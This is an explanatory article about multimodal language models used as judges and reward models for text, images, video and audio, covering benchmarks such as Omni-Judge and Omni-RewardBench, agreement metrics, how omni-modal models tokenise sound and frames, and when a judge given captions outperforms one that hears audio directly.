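# Multimodal language models as judges and reward models for text, images, video and audio

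## What a multimodal judge is and how its agreement with people is measured

A multimodal judge is an AI model that grades another model's output when that output, or the material it responds to, includes images, video or sound as well as text. Developers use these judges to compare models, pick the best of several outputs, and provide a training signal. Most are large language models that also take in images or sound. Their grades are useful only to the extent that they match the grades people would give, and much of the research on judges consists of measuring this agreement.

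*Omni-Judge* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a typical study of a multimodal judge. It used 300 prompts that real users had written for video generators. OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google DeepMind's Veo 3, which both produce video with a soundtrack, each made a clip from every prompt. Sora 2's clips were ten seconds long and Veo 3's were eight. To compare them, the study used Qwen3-Omni, an open model that takes in text, video and audio. The model was given the prompt, sampled frames, the soundtrack and written instructions for scoring on a scale from 1 to 5. One prompt asked for a Scandinavian bedroom with plants and a girl working at a computer. In its reasoning about one of the resulting clips, the model identified the furniture and plants, matched the sound of typing to the girl at the keyboard, and concluded that text, picture and sound fit together very well.

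The judge, Qwen3-Omni, graded each clip separately, and the two generators, Veo 3 and Sora 2, were then compared by their grades. Which one wins also depends on the question, and Liang and colleagues asked nine, from picture quality to the timing of the sound. Six PhD students scored the same clips. On average, they rated Veo 3 higher for video quality (4.49 against 4.32) and Sora 2 higher for how well the picture followed the prompt (4.73 against 4.45). The judge's averages ranked the generators in the same order as the students' on seven of the nine questions. On the other two, the timing of sound against picture and the pleasantness of the sound, the judge favoured Sora 2 and the students favoured Veo 3. The judge and the students agreed far less on individual clips than on these averages.

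### Judges, reward models and the tasks they grade

A *modality* is a kind of input or output: text, image, video or audio. An *omni-modal* model takes in text, images or video, and audio directly. Usage varies, though, and *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) refers to "omni" reward models but covers only text and images.

A *judge* is any model that grades another model's output, either by scoring it or by choosing between outputs. A *reward model* is a judge whose verdict is used as a number to select outputs or train a model. The same network can do both jobs, and papers distinguish the two terms differently. Wu (2025), in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, extends "reward model" to include hand-written rules and mentions "verifier" and "evaluator" as other names for it. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, treat a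 prompted judge as one type of reward model.

For developers, how a judge is built matters more than what it is called. A scalar reward model has an extra output layer that returns a single number, and its developers train it on pairs of outputs in which people have marked the better one. A generative reward model writes a critique and a verdict, as Qwen3-Omni did in the bedroom example. Anyone with access to a capable model can make one by writing a prompt, which is why Yasunaga and colleagues tested only generative judges.

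The judge's job also changes with the task. An *understanding task* asks for text about an image, a video or a sound, while a *generation task* asks for an image, a video or a sound as the output. The benchmark in *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has nine tasks. Three are understanding tasks: answering questions about an image, a video or an audio clip. Five are generation tasks: making an image, a video, a sound or a 3D object from a text description, and editing an existing image. The ninth has text as both input and output. In an understanding task, the judge reads two answers and has to check them against the source material, whereas in a generation task it has to perceive the outputs themselves, and a flaw may last a fraction of a second. Jin and colleagues rendered each 3D object from several angles so that a judge of images could grade it.

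An omni-modal judge has to justify its use over cheaper or narrower tools. One such tool is the *single-modality judge*, a language model that takes only text, or text plus one other kind of input. Liang and colleagues point out that earlier language-model judges of generated video worked almost entirely on silent footage. One of their Veo 3 clips has the sound of typing while the hands on screen stay still, and a judge without the soundtrack can't detect the mismatch unless someone gives it a written description of the sound.

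The other alternative is the *specialist metric*, a smaller model or formula that scores one property. CLAP converts a text and a sound into lists of numbers and measures how close the two lists are, and ViCLIP does the same for text and video. Synchformer estimates whether sounds and movements coincide. These metrics give a score but no reason for it, and some cannot grade a single clip. Fréchet Video Distance compares the statistics of a whole set of generated videos with those of a reference set, so it may help to rank Sora 2 against Veo 3 but cannot be used to judge which bedroom clip is better.

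Before language models served as judges, developers relied on specialist metrics. For text, they long used BLEU and ROUGE, which count words shared with a reference answer, and later BERTScore, which compares meanings numerically. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that all three often track human preferences poorly on open-ended answers. For images, CLIPScore (2021) measured the similarity of picture and prompt but often missed errors of composition. Successors such as TIFA and VQAScore ask a model questions about the picture. In 2023 researchers began prompting language models to grade text directly. Vision-language judges followed in 2024, when *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven models on images with text. Benchmarks that also cover sound are more recent: Jin and colleagues' dates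 from October 2025 and the Omni-Judge study from February 2026. In September 2026, *Qwen3.8-Omni* reported a score of 63.4 on a test of joint video and audio understanding for a later generation of the model family that gave the bedroom verdict, against 53.8 for the intermediate Qwen3.5 release. That test measures comprehension, so it doesn't show how much of the gain carries over to judging.

### Why people are the reference, and why they disagree

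Researchers ask people to judge outputs such as images and background music, and treat their verdicts as the standard a multimodal judge should reproduce. Tests can check a program and an answer key can check a maths answer, but images are hard to verify automatically, as Hu and colleagues note, and no formula can determine whether background music suits a scene.

Collecting human judgments is expensive. For the three image-producing tasks in their benchmark, Hu and colleagues paid professional raters $85 an hour and had three raters assess each of about 5,900 pairs, for a total of about 17,700 judgments. If each judgment took five minutes, which is an assumption, the total would be about $125,000. Yasunaga and colleagues offered $250 an hour because they needed people who could check mathematics and college-level answers in 30 subjects. Liang and colleagues used six PhD students and Jin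 and colleagues used three, which costs less but means the reference judgments reflect a narrower range of tastes.

Raters can disagree even when they are paid well. In Yasunaga and colleagues' pilot, all three raters agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer was correct. Some were marking answers down over details that the image left unclear, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Unanimity rose to 75% after new instructions told raters to count only major errors and omissions. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from a loosely defined question, but raters still disagreed on a quarter of the cases.

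The remaining disagreement often has causes other than carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the sources of disagreement in preference data into ten categories and traces most cases to vague tasks or differing tastes in response style. Vague tasks also cause trouble when raters judge generated sound. Many of the 300 video prompts do not mention sound, so Sora 2 may add a narrator and Veo 3 may add music, and raters have no basis in the prompt for calling either one wrong. Raters can also disagree because their values differ. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the example of raters who weigh safety differently against other goods, and proposes training judges to predict the distribution of human verdicts instead of one correct label.

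Benchmark builders usually do the opposite and discard disputed cases. Jin and colleagues dropped 15% of their instances for conflicting preferences, after discarding 23% for badly framed criteria. Hu and colleagues removed pairs whose ratings were more than four points apart on a seven-point scale, pairs with an average close to the middle, and pairs that ended in a tie. Raters agreed 95.6% of the time on the remaining pairs, about half of the total, but this figure doesn't measure how often people agree about pictures in general. The same team had already used nine AI judges to remove pairs on which the judges were almost unanimous. The remaining pairs are therefore clear to people but hard for models, which makes the gap between human and model scores wider than it would be on a random sample.

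Measured agreement also depends on who the raters are. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed 10,461 comparisons between text answers, each labelled by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The two experts gave different labels in 50.1% of the comparisons. On the 2,885 items where each group was unanimous, the experts and the crowd chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha then ran three language-model judges on a sample and kept the items where swapping the order of the answers did not change the verdict. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer could raise a judge's "human agreement" by that much by replacing expert labels with crowd labels. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of creative generation, warns that when raters agree barely more than they would by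 chance, a majority vote reflects whoever happened to be in the sample.

### Accuracy on pairs

When a judge chooses between two outputs, the usual measure is accuracy, or human agreement, which is the share of its choices that match the raters' majority. If people have compared ten pairs of clips and the judge picks their winner in seven, its accuracy is 70%. The baseline is 50%, the average score from flipping a coin, but a coin would also match seven or more of the ten about one time in six. With 1,000 pairs, chance affects the score much less, and a coin would nearly always score between 47% and 53%.

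When a judge chooses between two answers, random guessing is right about 50% of the time, so accuracy well below that points to a consistent error. Yasunaga and colleagues gave judges a photograph of a person, asked whether that person was rich or poor, and offered two answers, one of which was "unclear". The smaller of the two Llama models they tested chose that unbiased answer only 20.9% of the time.

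Many judges tend to favor whichever output comes first, which can distort their measured agreement with people. Hu and colleagues therefore present every pair twice, with the outputs swapped, and count both verdicts. A judge that always picks the first output is right once per pair and scores exactly 50%.

If the judge may also declare a tie, there are three possible answers, and picking one at random matches people about 33% of the time, so scores with and without ties are not comparable. Chen and colleagues report 77.3% agreement for GPT-4V without ties and 63.6% with them, which are 27 and 30 points above chance, respectively. When people's answers are uneven, a judge can beat random guessing by always giving the most common one. If people prefer the first clip in five pairs out of ten, prefer the second in three, and call two ties, a judge that answers "first" every time scores 50%. Chance-corrected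 measures of agreement are designed to account for this imbalance.

### Rank correlation for scores

A judge that gives scores needs a different measure, because exact matches on a 1-to-5 scale are too strict a test. A judge might be a point more generous than people throughout and still sort good clips from bad ones perfectly. Rank correlation looks only at the order. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Take four clips with these invented scores:

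| Clip | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 |

Kendall's tau compares the clips in pairs, and four clips make six pairs. The judge orders five of them as people do and reverses A and B, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho uses the ranks. People rank the clips 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so rho is 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × (4² − 1)), or 0.80. Pearson's r, which many papers also report, uses the scores themselves and comes to 0.85. The same verdicts give three different figures, so judges have to be compared on the same coefficient.

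When no scores are tied, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2, here 5 out of 6. Real scores on a five-point scale contain many ties, and Liang and colleagues use tau-b, a variant that adjusts for them, so the conversion is only a rough guide to their results. On whether the sound suited the prompt, their judge reached 0.292 for Sora 2 clips, equivalent to ordering roughly 65% of pairs as people did. CLAP reached 0.122, or about 56%. On video quality, the judge reached 0.020, or 51%, barely above chance. Values can also be low when most clips have similar scores. For how well Sora 2's pictures followed the prompt, people gave an average of 4.73 out of 5 and the judge 4.82. With nearly every clip near the top of the scale, the order of the rest depends on small differences.

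The judge could do so well on averages without being able to tell a good clip from a bad one by the same generator. On video quality, it ranked Veo 3 ahead of Sora 2, as the students did, but its correlation with them was 0.020 within the Sora 2 clips and −0.041 within the Veo 3 clips. With only two generators to rank, random guessing would also have matched the students' order on about four or five of the nine questions.

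Jha found the same difference between averages and single items when comparing groups of people. Experts and crowd chose opposite winners on one item in eleven, but their labels ranked the six models identically (a tau of 1.00). Jha calculates that six models spaced this widely would keep their order about 72% of the time, but ten models over the same range would do so only 14% of the time. Averaging cancels scattered errors if the models are far enough apart, but it doesn't remove a consistent error, such as a preference for the wrong soundtrack. A judge with unreliable single verdicts can therefore be good enough for finding out which of two generators is better overall, but choosing between two bedroom clips, or rewarding one of them in training, depends on the single verdict being right.

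## How omni-modal models take in text, images, video and sound

A multimodal judge can grade only what reaches its language model, and most of a video clip does not. The model converts pictures and sound into *tokens*, the units that a language model processes. A text token is a word or part of a word. An image or audio token is a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, that summarises a patch of the picture or a slice of time. If the tokens leave out a flaw, rewording the prompt cannot help the judge detect it.

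### One clip through Qwen3-Omni

*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) documents most of the design of Qwen3-Omni, the judge that graded the bedroom clips. For example, the model might receive a ten-second clip with a soundtrack and 240 frames, at 24 frames a second.

The software resamples the soundtrack to 16,000 measurements a second, or 160,000 for the clip. From these it computes a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is in each of 128 frequency bands, using a 25-millisecond window that moves forward 10 milliseconds at a time. The result is about 1,000 columns of 128 numbers. An audio encoder, a neural network with about 650 million parameters, reduces every eight columns to one and relates each result to the sound around it. It produces 12.5 tokens per second of sound, or 125 for the soundtrack, each covering 80 milliseconds.

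For the picture, the software picks some of the 240 frames and passes them to a vision encoder of about 540 million parameters. The developers describe the frame rate only as "dynamic" and give no token count per frame. At two frames a second, the software would pick 20 frames. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) gives token figures for an open model of the same size. That model's encoder cuts a frame of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 patches, and the model merges every four into one, which leaves 256 tokens. At 256 tokens each, 20 frames come to 5,120 tokens, about 40 times as many as the soundtrack.

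Neither encoder produces numbers in the form the language model uses for words. A small network called an adapter, or projector, converts them, and the converted tokens join the prompt in one long sequence. Qwen's developers kept the language model fixed while they trained the adapters and then the encoders on images and sounds paired with text. They then trained all the parts together. They had stopped training the encoder and adapter together while the language model was fixed, because the encoder could learn to compensate for the language model's weaknesses, which could make its perception worse.

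The model also has to match each sound to the right frame. Qwen3-Omni gives every image and audio token a position in time, height and width. One step in time is 80 milliseconds, the length of an audio token. Counting from the start of the clip, a frame at four seconds gets time position 50, and so does the audio token that covers 4.00 to 4.08 seconds. All patches of the frame share that time position but have different height and width positions. The model applies the positions by rotating the numbers inside each token, with 24 rotation angles for time and 20 each for height and width. The strength of the link between two tokens can then depend on how far apart they are in time and space.

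Finally, the language model writes its critique and score one token at a time, drawing on the whole sequence. It has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. A second component can turn replies into speech, but a judge that gives its verdict in text doesn't need it.

### Separate encoders, and models without them

Most omni-modal models, like Qwen3-Omni, connect encoders to a language model already trained on text. The word "native" doesn't distinguish this design from others, since Alibaba uses it for its Qwen omni models, which start from a trained language model, and Google uses it for the whole Gemma 4 family, which includes both designs.

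Training a model to handle sound could make it worse at handling text or images, which would matter when choosing between one judge for everything and several narrower ones. Xu and colleagues tested this by pretraining three models of equal size: one on text, one for vision, and one on the same text and image data plus sound. The omni-modal model scored 81.7 on a general-knowledge test, against 81.2 for the text model. On college-level questions with images, it scored 59.3, against 57.2 for the vision model. It did worse than the vision model on two other visual tests, by 2.4 points on short videos and 2.1 on everyday photographs. Xu and colleagues conclude that nothing degraded, but their results are better described as roughly even, with small losses in places.

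*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model from Google that has no encoders. The software cuts an image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels, and a single matrix multiplication turns each square into a token. It cuts sound into 40-millisecond pieces of 640 raw measurements and converts them the same way. Google trained this model from scratch on text, code, images and audio. The larger Gemma 4 models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, have a vision encoder but don't take audio, so a developer who wants a Gemma 4 judge that accepts audio has to use one of the three smaller models.

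In a model without encoders, images and sound could in principle influence each other from the first layer. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small, a similar model from Thinking Machines Lab, in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. They gave each model the same 1,000 recorded utterances several times, with different accompanying text and images. In Gemma, the representation of the speech hardly changed through the first 12 of 48 layers. They then ran the image, sound and question of a test item through the early layers separately and joined them only for the later layers. Accuracy was the same as when the model processed them together from the start.

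The early layers had in effect become encoders, so an encoder-free design is no reason to expect a judge to relate sound to images more closely. Input order also matters in Gemma 4 12B, which expects text, then images, then audio. Each token can use information only from earlier tokens, so the image tokens can't use information from the audio, while the audio tokens and the written answer can use information from both.

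### What changed in the 2026 models

Much recent work on these designs aims to fit longer recordings into the model. In the Qwen family, the time covered by each audio token rose from 40 milliseconds in *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) to 80 in Qwen3-Omni and 160 in both *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) and *Qwen3.8-Omni*.

Qwen3.5-Omni also writes the time into the sequence as text, in seconds, before each piece of video and at random intervals in the audio. Its developers had found that with position codes alone, the time positions in long videos became very large and widely spaced, which weakened the model's ability to connect distant events. Learning these positions also took large amounts of training video at many different frame rates. Qwen3.8-Omni keeps the written times and adds a second audio encoder that captures information about the direction, distance and movement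 of sounds in multichannel recordings.

Nemotron reduces the number of tokens used for a video's images by fusing every two consecutive frames into one. An optional second step drops patches that barely differ from the same patch a moment earlier. For a 512-frame video, fusing cuts the input from about 141,000 tokens to 75,000, and dropping half of the remaining patches cuts it to 42,000. With 256 frames per video, average accuracy on four tests fell only from 66.7 to 66.3.

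| Model | Report | One audio token covers | Audio tokens in ten seconds | Stated limits on the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | September 2025 | 80 ms | 125 | "Dynamic" frame rate |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | April 2026 | 160 ms | about 63 | About 400 seconds of 720p video at 1 frame a second |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | April 2026 | 80 ms | 125 | 256 to about 3,300 tokens per image; up to 256 frames in training |
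| Gemma 4 12B | July 2026 | 40 ms | 250 | At most 1,120 tokens per image |
| Qwen3.8-Omni | September 2026 | 160 ms | about 63 | "Dynamic" frame rate |

Qwen3.5-Omni is available only as an online service, and Alibaba discloses less about it than about Qwen3-Omni. The company published the size of every component of Qwen3-Omni but left the sizes out of the matching table for Qwen3.5-Omni. Dividing the newer model's limit of 256,000 tokens by 400 seconds of video gives at most about 650 tokens a second, but this doesn't show how the software processes the frames first. The Qwen reports give scores for Google's Gemini models but no design details. Harwath and colleagues class Gemini with the models that run separate encoders side by side, but they cite a Google report from 2023, which is too old to show how a 2026 model works. A developer who uses a closed judge can still measure its limits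 by testing it, for instance by inserting a single black frame into some clips and counting how often the judge detects it.

### What the design keeps from a judge

Sampling two frames a second from a 24-frame-per-second clip means taking every twelfth frame. A flicker that lasts one frame has a 1 in 12 chance of reaching the judge, and one that lasts three frames has a 1 in 4 chance. A fault has to last half a second to be certain of appearing in one sampled frame, and a full second to be certain of appearing in two. The second frame matters when the fault is in the movement, such as a hand that jerks backwards. The gaps are much longer if a model takes 256 frames from a 30-minute video, which puts them about seven seconds apart.

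For short clips, though, sparse sampling saves computation but isn't needed to fit the model's context limit. All 240 frames of the example would take about 61,000 tokens at Nemotron's rate for small frames, or 31,000 after fusing, and the model accepts 256,000. Its optional pruning step keeps the patches that change most, so it might be more likely to keep a flicker. However, NVIDIA tested this step on questions about video content, and those scores don't show whether brief visual faults survive pruning.

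Sound has no such gaps. The 25-millisecond windows overlap and cover the whole soundtrack, so they always capture a five-millisecond click. But the click shares its token with 75 milliseconds of other sound in Qwen3-Omni and 155 in Qwen3.5-Omni. Two clicks 50 milliseconds apart land in the same 80-millisecond token about 3 times in 8, and in the same 160-millisecond token about 7 times in 10. Because a token holds many numbers, the encoder may still record that there were two clicks, but they no longer have separate positions in time.

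Some sound is lost completely. A recording with 16,000 measurements a second can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz, and many people hear well beyond that. Qwen3.8-Omni's developers doubled the sampling rate of its speech output from 24,000 to 48,000 a second to improve the high frequencies, which adds only sound above 12,000 hertz. The model's audio input still runs at 16,000 measurements a second, so it couldn't grade the improvement. Nemotron also mixes all sound down to one channel, so it couldn't detect that a car passing on the left of the picture sounds from the right.

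A judge can compare the timing of sound and picture only as precisely as the coarser input allows, and that is usually the picture. If a door is open in one sampled frame and shut in the next, half a second later, it closed at some point in between. A slam at any point in that interval would match the frames, even if it came 300 milliseconds after the door shut. Sparse frames may be one reason the judge in Liang and colleagues' study disagreed with the students about timing.

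Fine detail depends on how many tokens the judge spends on each image. Gemma 4 models can work with a cap of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens, each covering 48 by 48 pixels. The software resizes the image to fit by multiplying its height and width by

√(N × 48² / (height × width)),

where N is the cap, and then rounds down to whole tokens. For a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and a cap of 280, the factor is 0.56, and lettering 20 pixels high shrinks to about 11. With a cap of 70 it shrinks to about 5 pixels and is probably illegible. With 1,120 the frame doesn't need to shrink at all.

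Google measured how a lower token cap affects scores. On questions about infographics, which are full of small text, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma scored 92.0 with 1,120 tokens and 82.8 with 280. The encoder-free 12B model fell from 88.4 to 58.7. A smaller Gemma with a vision encoder lost 15 points, half as much, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the missing encoder. On college-level problems with images, the 12B model lost only 1.4 points. A judge that checks the lettering on a poster therefore needs the high cap, while one that checks whether the right objects are present may not. In video, using more tokens per frame leaves room for fewer frames, so 22,400 tokens can cover 20 frames at 1,120 tokens each or 80 frames at 280.

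### Whether the models combine sight and sound

A model can receive both picture and sound and still rely on only one of them. OmniBench, which Harwath and colleagues used, has 1,142 questions, each written to require both a still image and an audio clip. *OmniVideoBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same requirement to video, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about 628 videos of up to 30 minutes. One question asks where a poster hangs relative to a person whom the model can identify only from something said aloud. Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove questions that it could answer from picture or sound alone, and a text-only model to find questions whose wording revealed the answer.

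Scores on these questions have risen quickly. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from March 2025, scored 56.1% on OmniBench but only 29.3% on OmniVideoBench, where guessing among four options gives 25%. On OmniVideoBench, Qwen3-Omni (September 2025) reached 38.4% and Gemini 3.0 Pro (November 2025) reached 61.8%. By September 2026, *Qwen3.8-Omni* listed Gemini 3.8 Flash at 65.2% and Qwen3.8-Omni at 63.4%. People with unlimited time scored 82.7%. OmniVideoBench doesn't test whether models notice flickers or clicks, because it excludes questions that depend on the frame rate or on something that happens in an instant.

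Part of the improvement may come from training on video with sound. It made up about 2% of the tokens in the main training stage of Qwen3-Omni, about 7% for Qwen3.5-Omni and 12% for Qwen3.8-Omni. Their OmniVideoBench scores were 38.4, 53.8 and 63.4. The models also differ in size and in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the data.

Li and colleagues ran a more direct test on two older models by switching the sound off. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 41.5% to 31.3%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 29.3% to 26.4%. Even with sound, the Qwen model did no better than a vision-only Qwen model of the same size, which scored 29.8% on silent video. The Gemini result is harder to interpret because the same model had been used to remove questions it could answer with one input, which lowers its score without sound. Li and colleagues did not repeat the test on Gemini 3.0 Pro or Qwen3-Omni.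 The newest models' high scores on questions built to need both inputs suggest that they combine them, but how much their scores would fall without one of the inputs is still unknown.

Models have also done better with speech than with music. On OmniVideoBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 61.7% of the speech questions correctly and 38.5% of the music questions. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3.0 Pro, at 64.1% and 52.8%, though these figures are rough because there were only 91 music questions. A likely reason for the gap is how audio encoders are trained. Nine-tenths of the training data for Qwen3-Omni's encoder was for transcribing speech, which rewards getting the words right but does little to reward preserving the mood of a melody or the tone of a voice. Even speech has been a weaker input than text. Qwen3.5-Omni's developers found that it answered spoken questions less well than the same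 questions in writing, and they added a training stage to close the gap.

Longer reasoning doesn't make up for weak perception. The version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons at length before answering got 2.2% of words wrong when transcribing clear English speech, compared with 1.2% for the ordinary version. It correctly identified the genre of a piece of music 89% of the time, compared with 93% for the ordinary version. Xu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may make the model more likely to invent things on purely perceptual tasks.

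Qwen3.8-Omni did better when it could use tools to fetch chosen stretches of video and sound instead of taking in the whole recording at once. Its OmniVideoBench score rose from 63.4% to 67.8%, while the average number of tokens per question fell from about 146,000 to 79,000. Gemini 3.8 Flash with the same tools reached 70.1%. A judge with such tools could examine one second of video frame by frame, but only if something in its first, coarser look made that second seem suspicious.

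## Choosing between an omni-modal judge, a judge given captions and a specialist

A developer could use one of three methods to grade the Veo 3 clip with the mismatched typing sound. An omni-modal judge would process the video and audio directly. A judge given captions might receive the frames and a separate audio model's description of the sound. A specialist such as Synchformer would check only the timing.

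An omni-modal judge can use the soundtrack when it answers the question, whereas captions are usually written before anyone knows which details will matter. "Someone types on a keyboard" describes the sound fairly but omits the time of each keystroke, and the judge can't recover what the caption leaves out. However, captions let a developer use the strongest reasoning model available, even one that takes no audio. The developer can also upgrade the captioner and the judge separately, reuse one caption for many answers, and read the caption to find out why a verdict went wrong. Developers tune a specialist for one kind of output or one property, so it can be more accurate there than a general model many times its size.

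A rough calculation gives an idea of how good the captions have to be. Suppose a judge chooses correctly with probability a when the caption contains what it needs, and guesses when it doesn't. If a share c of the captions are adequate, the judge's accuracy on pairs is

c × a + (1 − c) × 0.5.

A judge given captions beats an omni-modal judge with accuracy p when c, the share of captions that are adequate, is greater than (p − 0.5) / (a − 0.5). Here a is the captioned judge's accuracy when the caption is adequate, and the formula assumes it performs at chance otherwise. With invented figures of 80% for p and 90% for a, more than three captions in four have to be adequate. The formula overestimates the judge's accuracy when captions are false and not merely incomplete, since a false description can push a judge below chance. It can also underestimate accuracy, because a judge that is missing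 the sound may still have good grounds for preferring one answer.

### Direct listening against captions

*Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 1,375 questions. Each question has a picture or video, an audio clip and two text answers, and the judge must pick the better answer. These are understanding tasks, so the results don't cover generated clips. The questions come from four existing tests. The largest share, 557 questions, comes from AVHBench, which tests whether models hallucinate sounds because of the visuals or visuals because of the sounds.

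For judges without audio input, a small open model called Qwen2-Audio described the sound in text. Every judge evaluated each pair in both orders, and the accuracies here average the two orders.

| Judge | How it received the sound | Accuracy | Accuracy with no sound or caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | directly | 83.8% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | caption | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | caption | 78.8% | 76.4% |
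| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | caption | 75.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | directly | 74.0% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | caption | 67.4% | 59.0% |

(The running text of the paper gives 82.5% for GPT-4o and 79.1% for InternVL3-78B as averages, but those are the scores for one order.)

With 1,375 questions, chance can move a score by about two points in either direction, so Gemini's lead over GPT-4o could be due to chance. When Chan and colleagues replaced Qwen2-Audio with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the captioner, GPT-4o's score rose to 83.1%, nearly closing the gap. The 13 vision-language judges gained 1.6 points on average, though two of the smallest got slightly worse.

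Removing the sound lowered scores surprisingly little. Gemini lost 3.1 points without it, and still scored 78.6% with the sound but no picture. GPT-4o scored 79.3% with neither sound nor caption. This is probably partly because the answers themselves contain clues. One question asks what a man does after catching a fish. The rejected answer is that the video doesn't show it, while the preferred answer goes through the options and picks one. A judge could choose the preferred answer without any recording. Chan and colleagues did not test judges with both picture and sound removed, so nobody knows how many questions a judge could get right from the wording alone. For the strongest judges, though, hearing the sound or reading a description of it added only about three points, so neither method could beat the other by much.

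Captions helped some of the weaker models more, raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 8 points and InternVL3-8B's by nearly 13. But they lowered InternVL3-2B's score from 54.0% to 43.5%, so a very small model may not be able to use the extra text.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which heard the audio directly, beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model of the same size and family, by 6.7 points when the latter had ordinary captions and by 2.4 when it had better ones. Hearing can't explain this lead, because the omni-modal model was 12.5 points ahead when neither had any sound. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B made up the difference, scoring 75.5% with the ordinary captions and 79.1% with the better ones. Among the open models of 2025, a large vision-language model with captions was the stronger judge, though it needed more computation.

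The reverse arrangement, in which an audio model reads a description of the picture, worked badly. Three such judges scored between 55.5% and 65.9%. The captions were not the main weakness, since the scores changed by less than 1.5 points when GPT-4o wrote them instead of a two-billion-parameter model. The audio models themselves were apparently poor judges. A developer who has to caption one input should therefore choose the model that reasons best and caption whichever input that model can't process.

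The grading method can also change the judges' ranking. In a second test, the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and Chan and colleagues counted ties as errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 71.9%, behind InternVL3-78B (75.9%) and GPT-4o (75.3%), both given captions, and Ola-7B (75.8%), a small open omni-modal model.

### How the judges went wrong

Chan and colleagues describe three types of failure and illustrate each with one case. They don't count how often each occurs.

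In a *perception failure*, the judge misidentifies what it sees or hears. In one example, the question was which of four pictured instruments matched an audio clip of a short, repeating drum beat. One answer was the drums and the other was the French horn. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B preferred the French horn and criticised the correct answer for mistaking the sound for drums. A caption that read "drum beat" would have prevented this, even for a judge with no audio input.

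*Modality dominance* means that the judge relies on one input and neglects the other. In one example, a video shows a woman standing on a rock in water with no visible waves, while the soundtrack has continuous splashing. The judge had to choose between two answers to whether the water is making a sound. The answer "no" came with a careful analysis of the picture, and the answer "yes" came with almost no explanation. The same Qwen model chose "no", partly because the other answer didn't mention the visual content. A caption might help here in a different way, by putting the sound into the prompt as words, which the judge is less likely to overlook.

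In the third case, a *cross-modal fusion failure*, the judge perceives both inputs correctly but combines them badly. In one example, a video shows a man and a puppy playing in the sea, while the soundtrack has waves and a woman speaking. Asked whether picture and sound match, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the answer "no" because the woman isn't visible, although she could easily be filming or standing nearby. Gemini had perceived all the relevant information, so neither a better encoder nor a better caption would have corrected the verdict. This type of error is the best reason to prioritise strong reasoning over direct perception when choosing a judge.

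### Whether the labels favour caption-fed judges

Models drafted the labels in this benchmark, and most of those models worked from captions. Eight models answered each question, and a partly overlapping group of eight scored the answers. In each group, only two models could take in both sound and picture. The other six read a caption describing the sound or the picture.

The procedure turned scores into ranks, because some models give higher scores than others. Each scoring model ranked the eight answers to a question, giving seven points to the top answer, six to the next and so on down to none for the last. The procedure discarded any answer whose scores varied too much between models. Of the remaining answers, the one with the most points became the preferred answer and the one with the fewest became the rejected one.

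All eight scoring models also had the correct answer in their prompt, which limits how much poor captions could distort the scores. A model given the answer "pulling the window" can mark down "pulling the door" without the audio. Mislabelled pairs that favour caption-fed judges are therefore probably uncommon.

The choice of pairs is a more serious concern. If a caption left out the decisive sound, models that relied on the caption may have disagreed with those that heard the audio, and the filter would have removed the disputed answers. That would leave a benchmark of questions that models can answer well from captions. The style of the answers could also favor caption-fed models. One preferred answer refers to an "audio transcript", which a caption-fed model has in its prompt and an omni-modal model doesn't.

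Graduate researchers in computer science then reviewed every pair. They were told not to assume that the highest-scoring answer was the best, and they revised or discarded rankings they disagreed with. This review should have corrected wrong labels, although Chan and colleagues don't report how many changed. It could not restore questions the filter had already removed, and keeping only the pairs on which people clearly agreed narrowed the selection further.

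Some of the tested judges, including InternVL3-78B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, had helped draft the labels, so their scores may be too high. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash neither wrote answers nor drafted labels, so the comparison between them, a near-tie, is the least biased in the study. Any remaining bias in the choice of pairs probably helped GPT-4o.

### Captions on request

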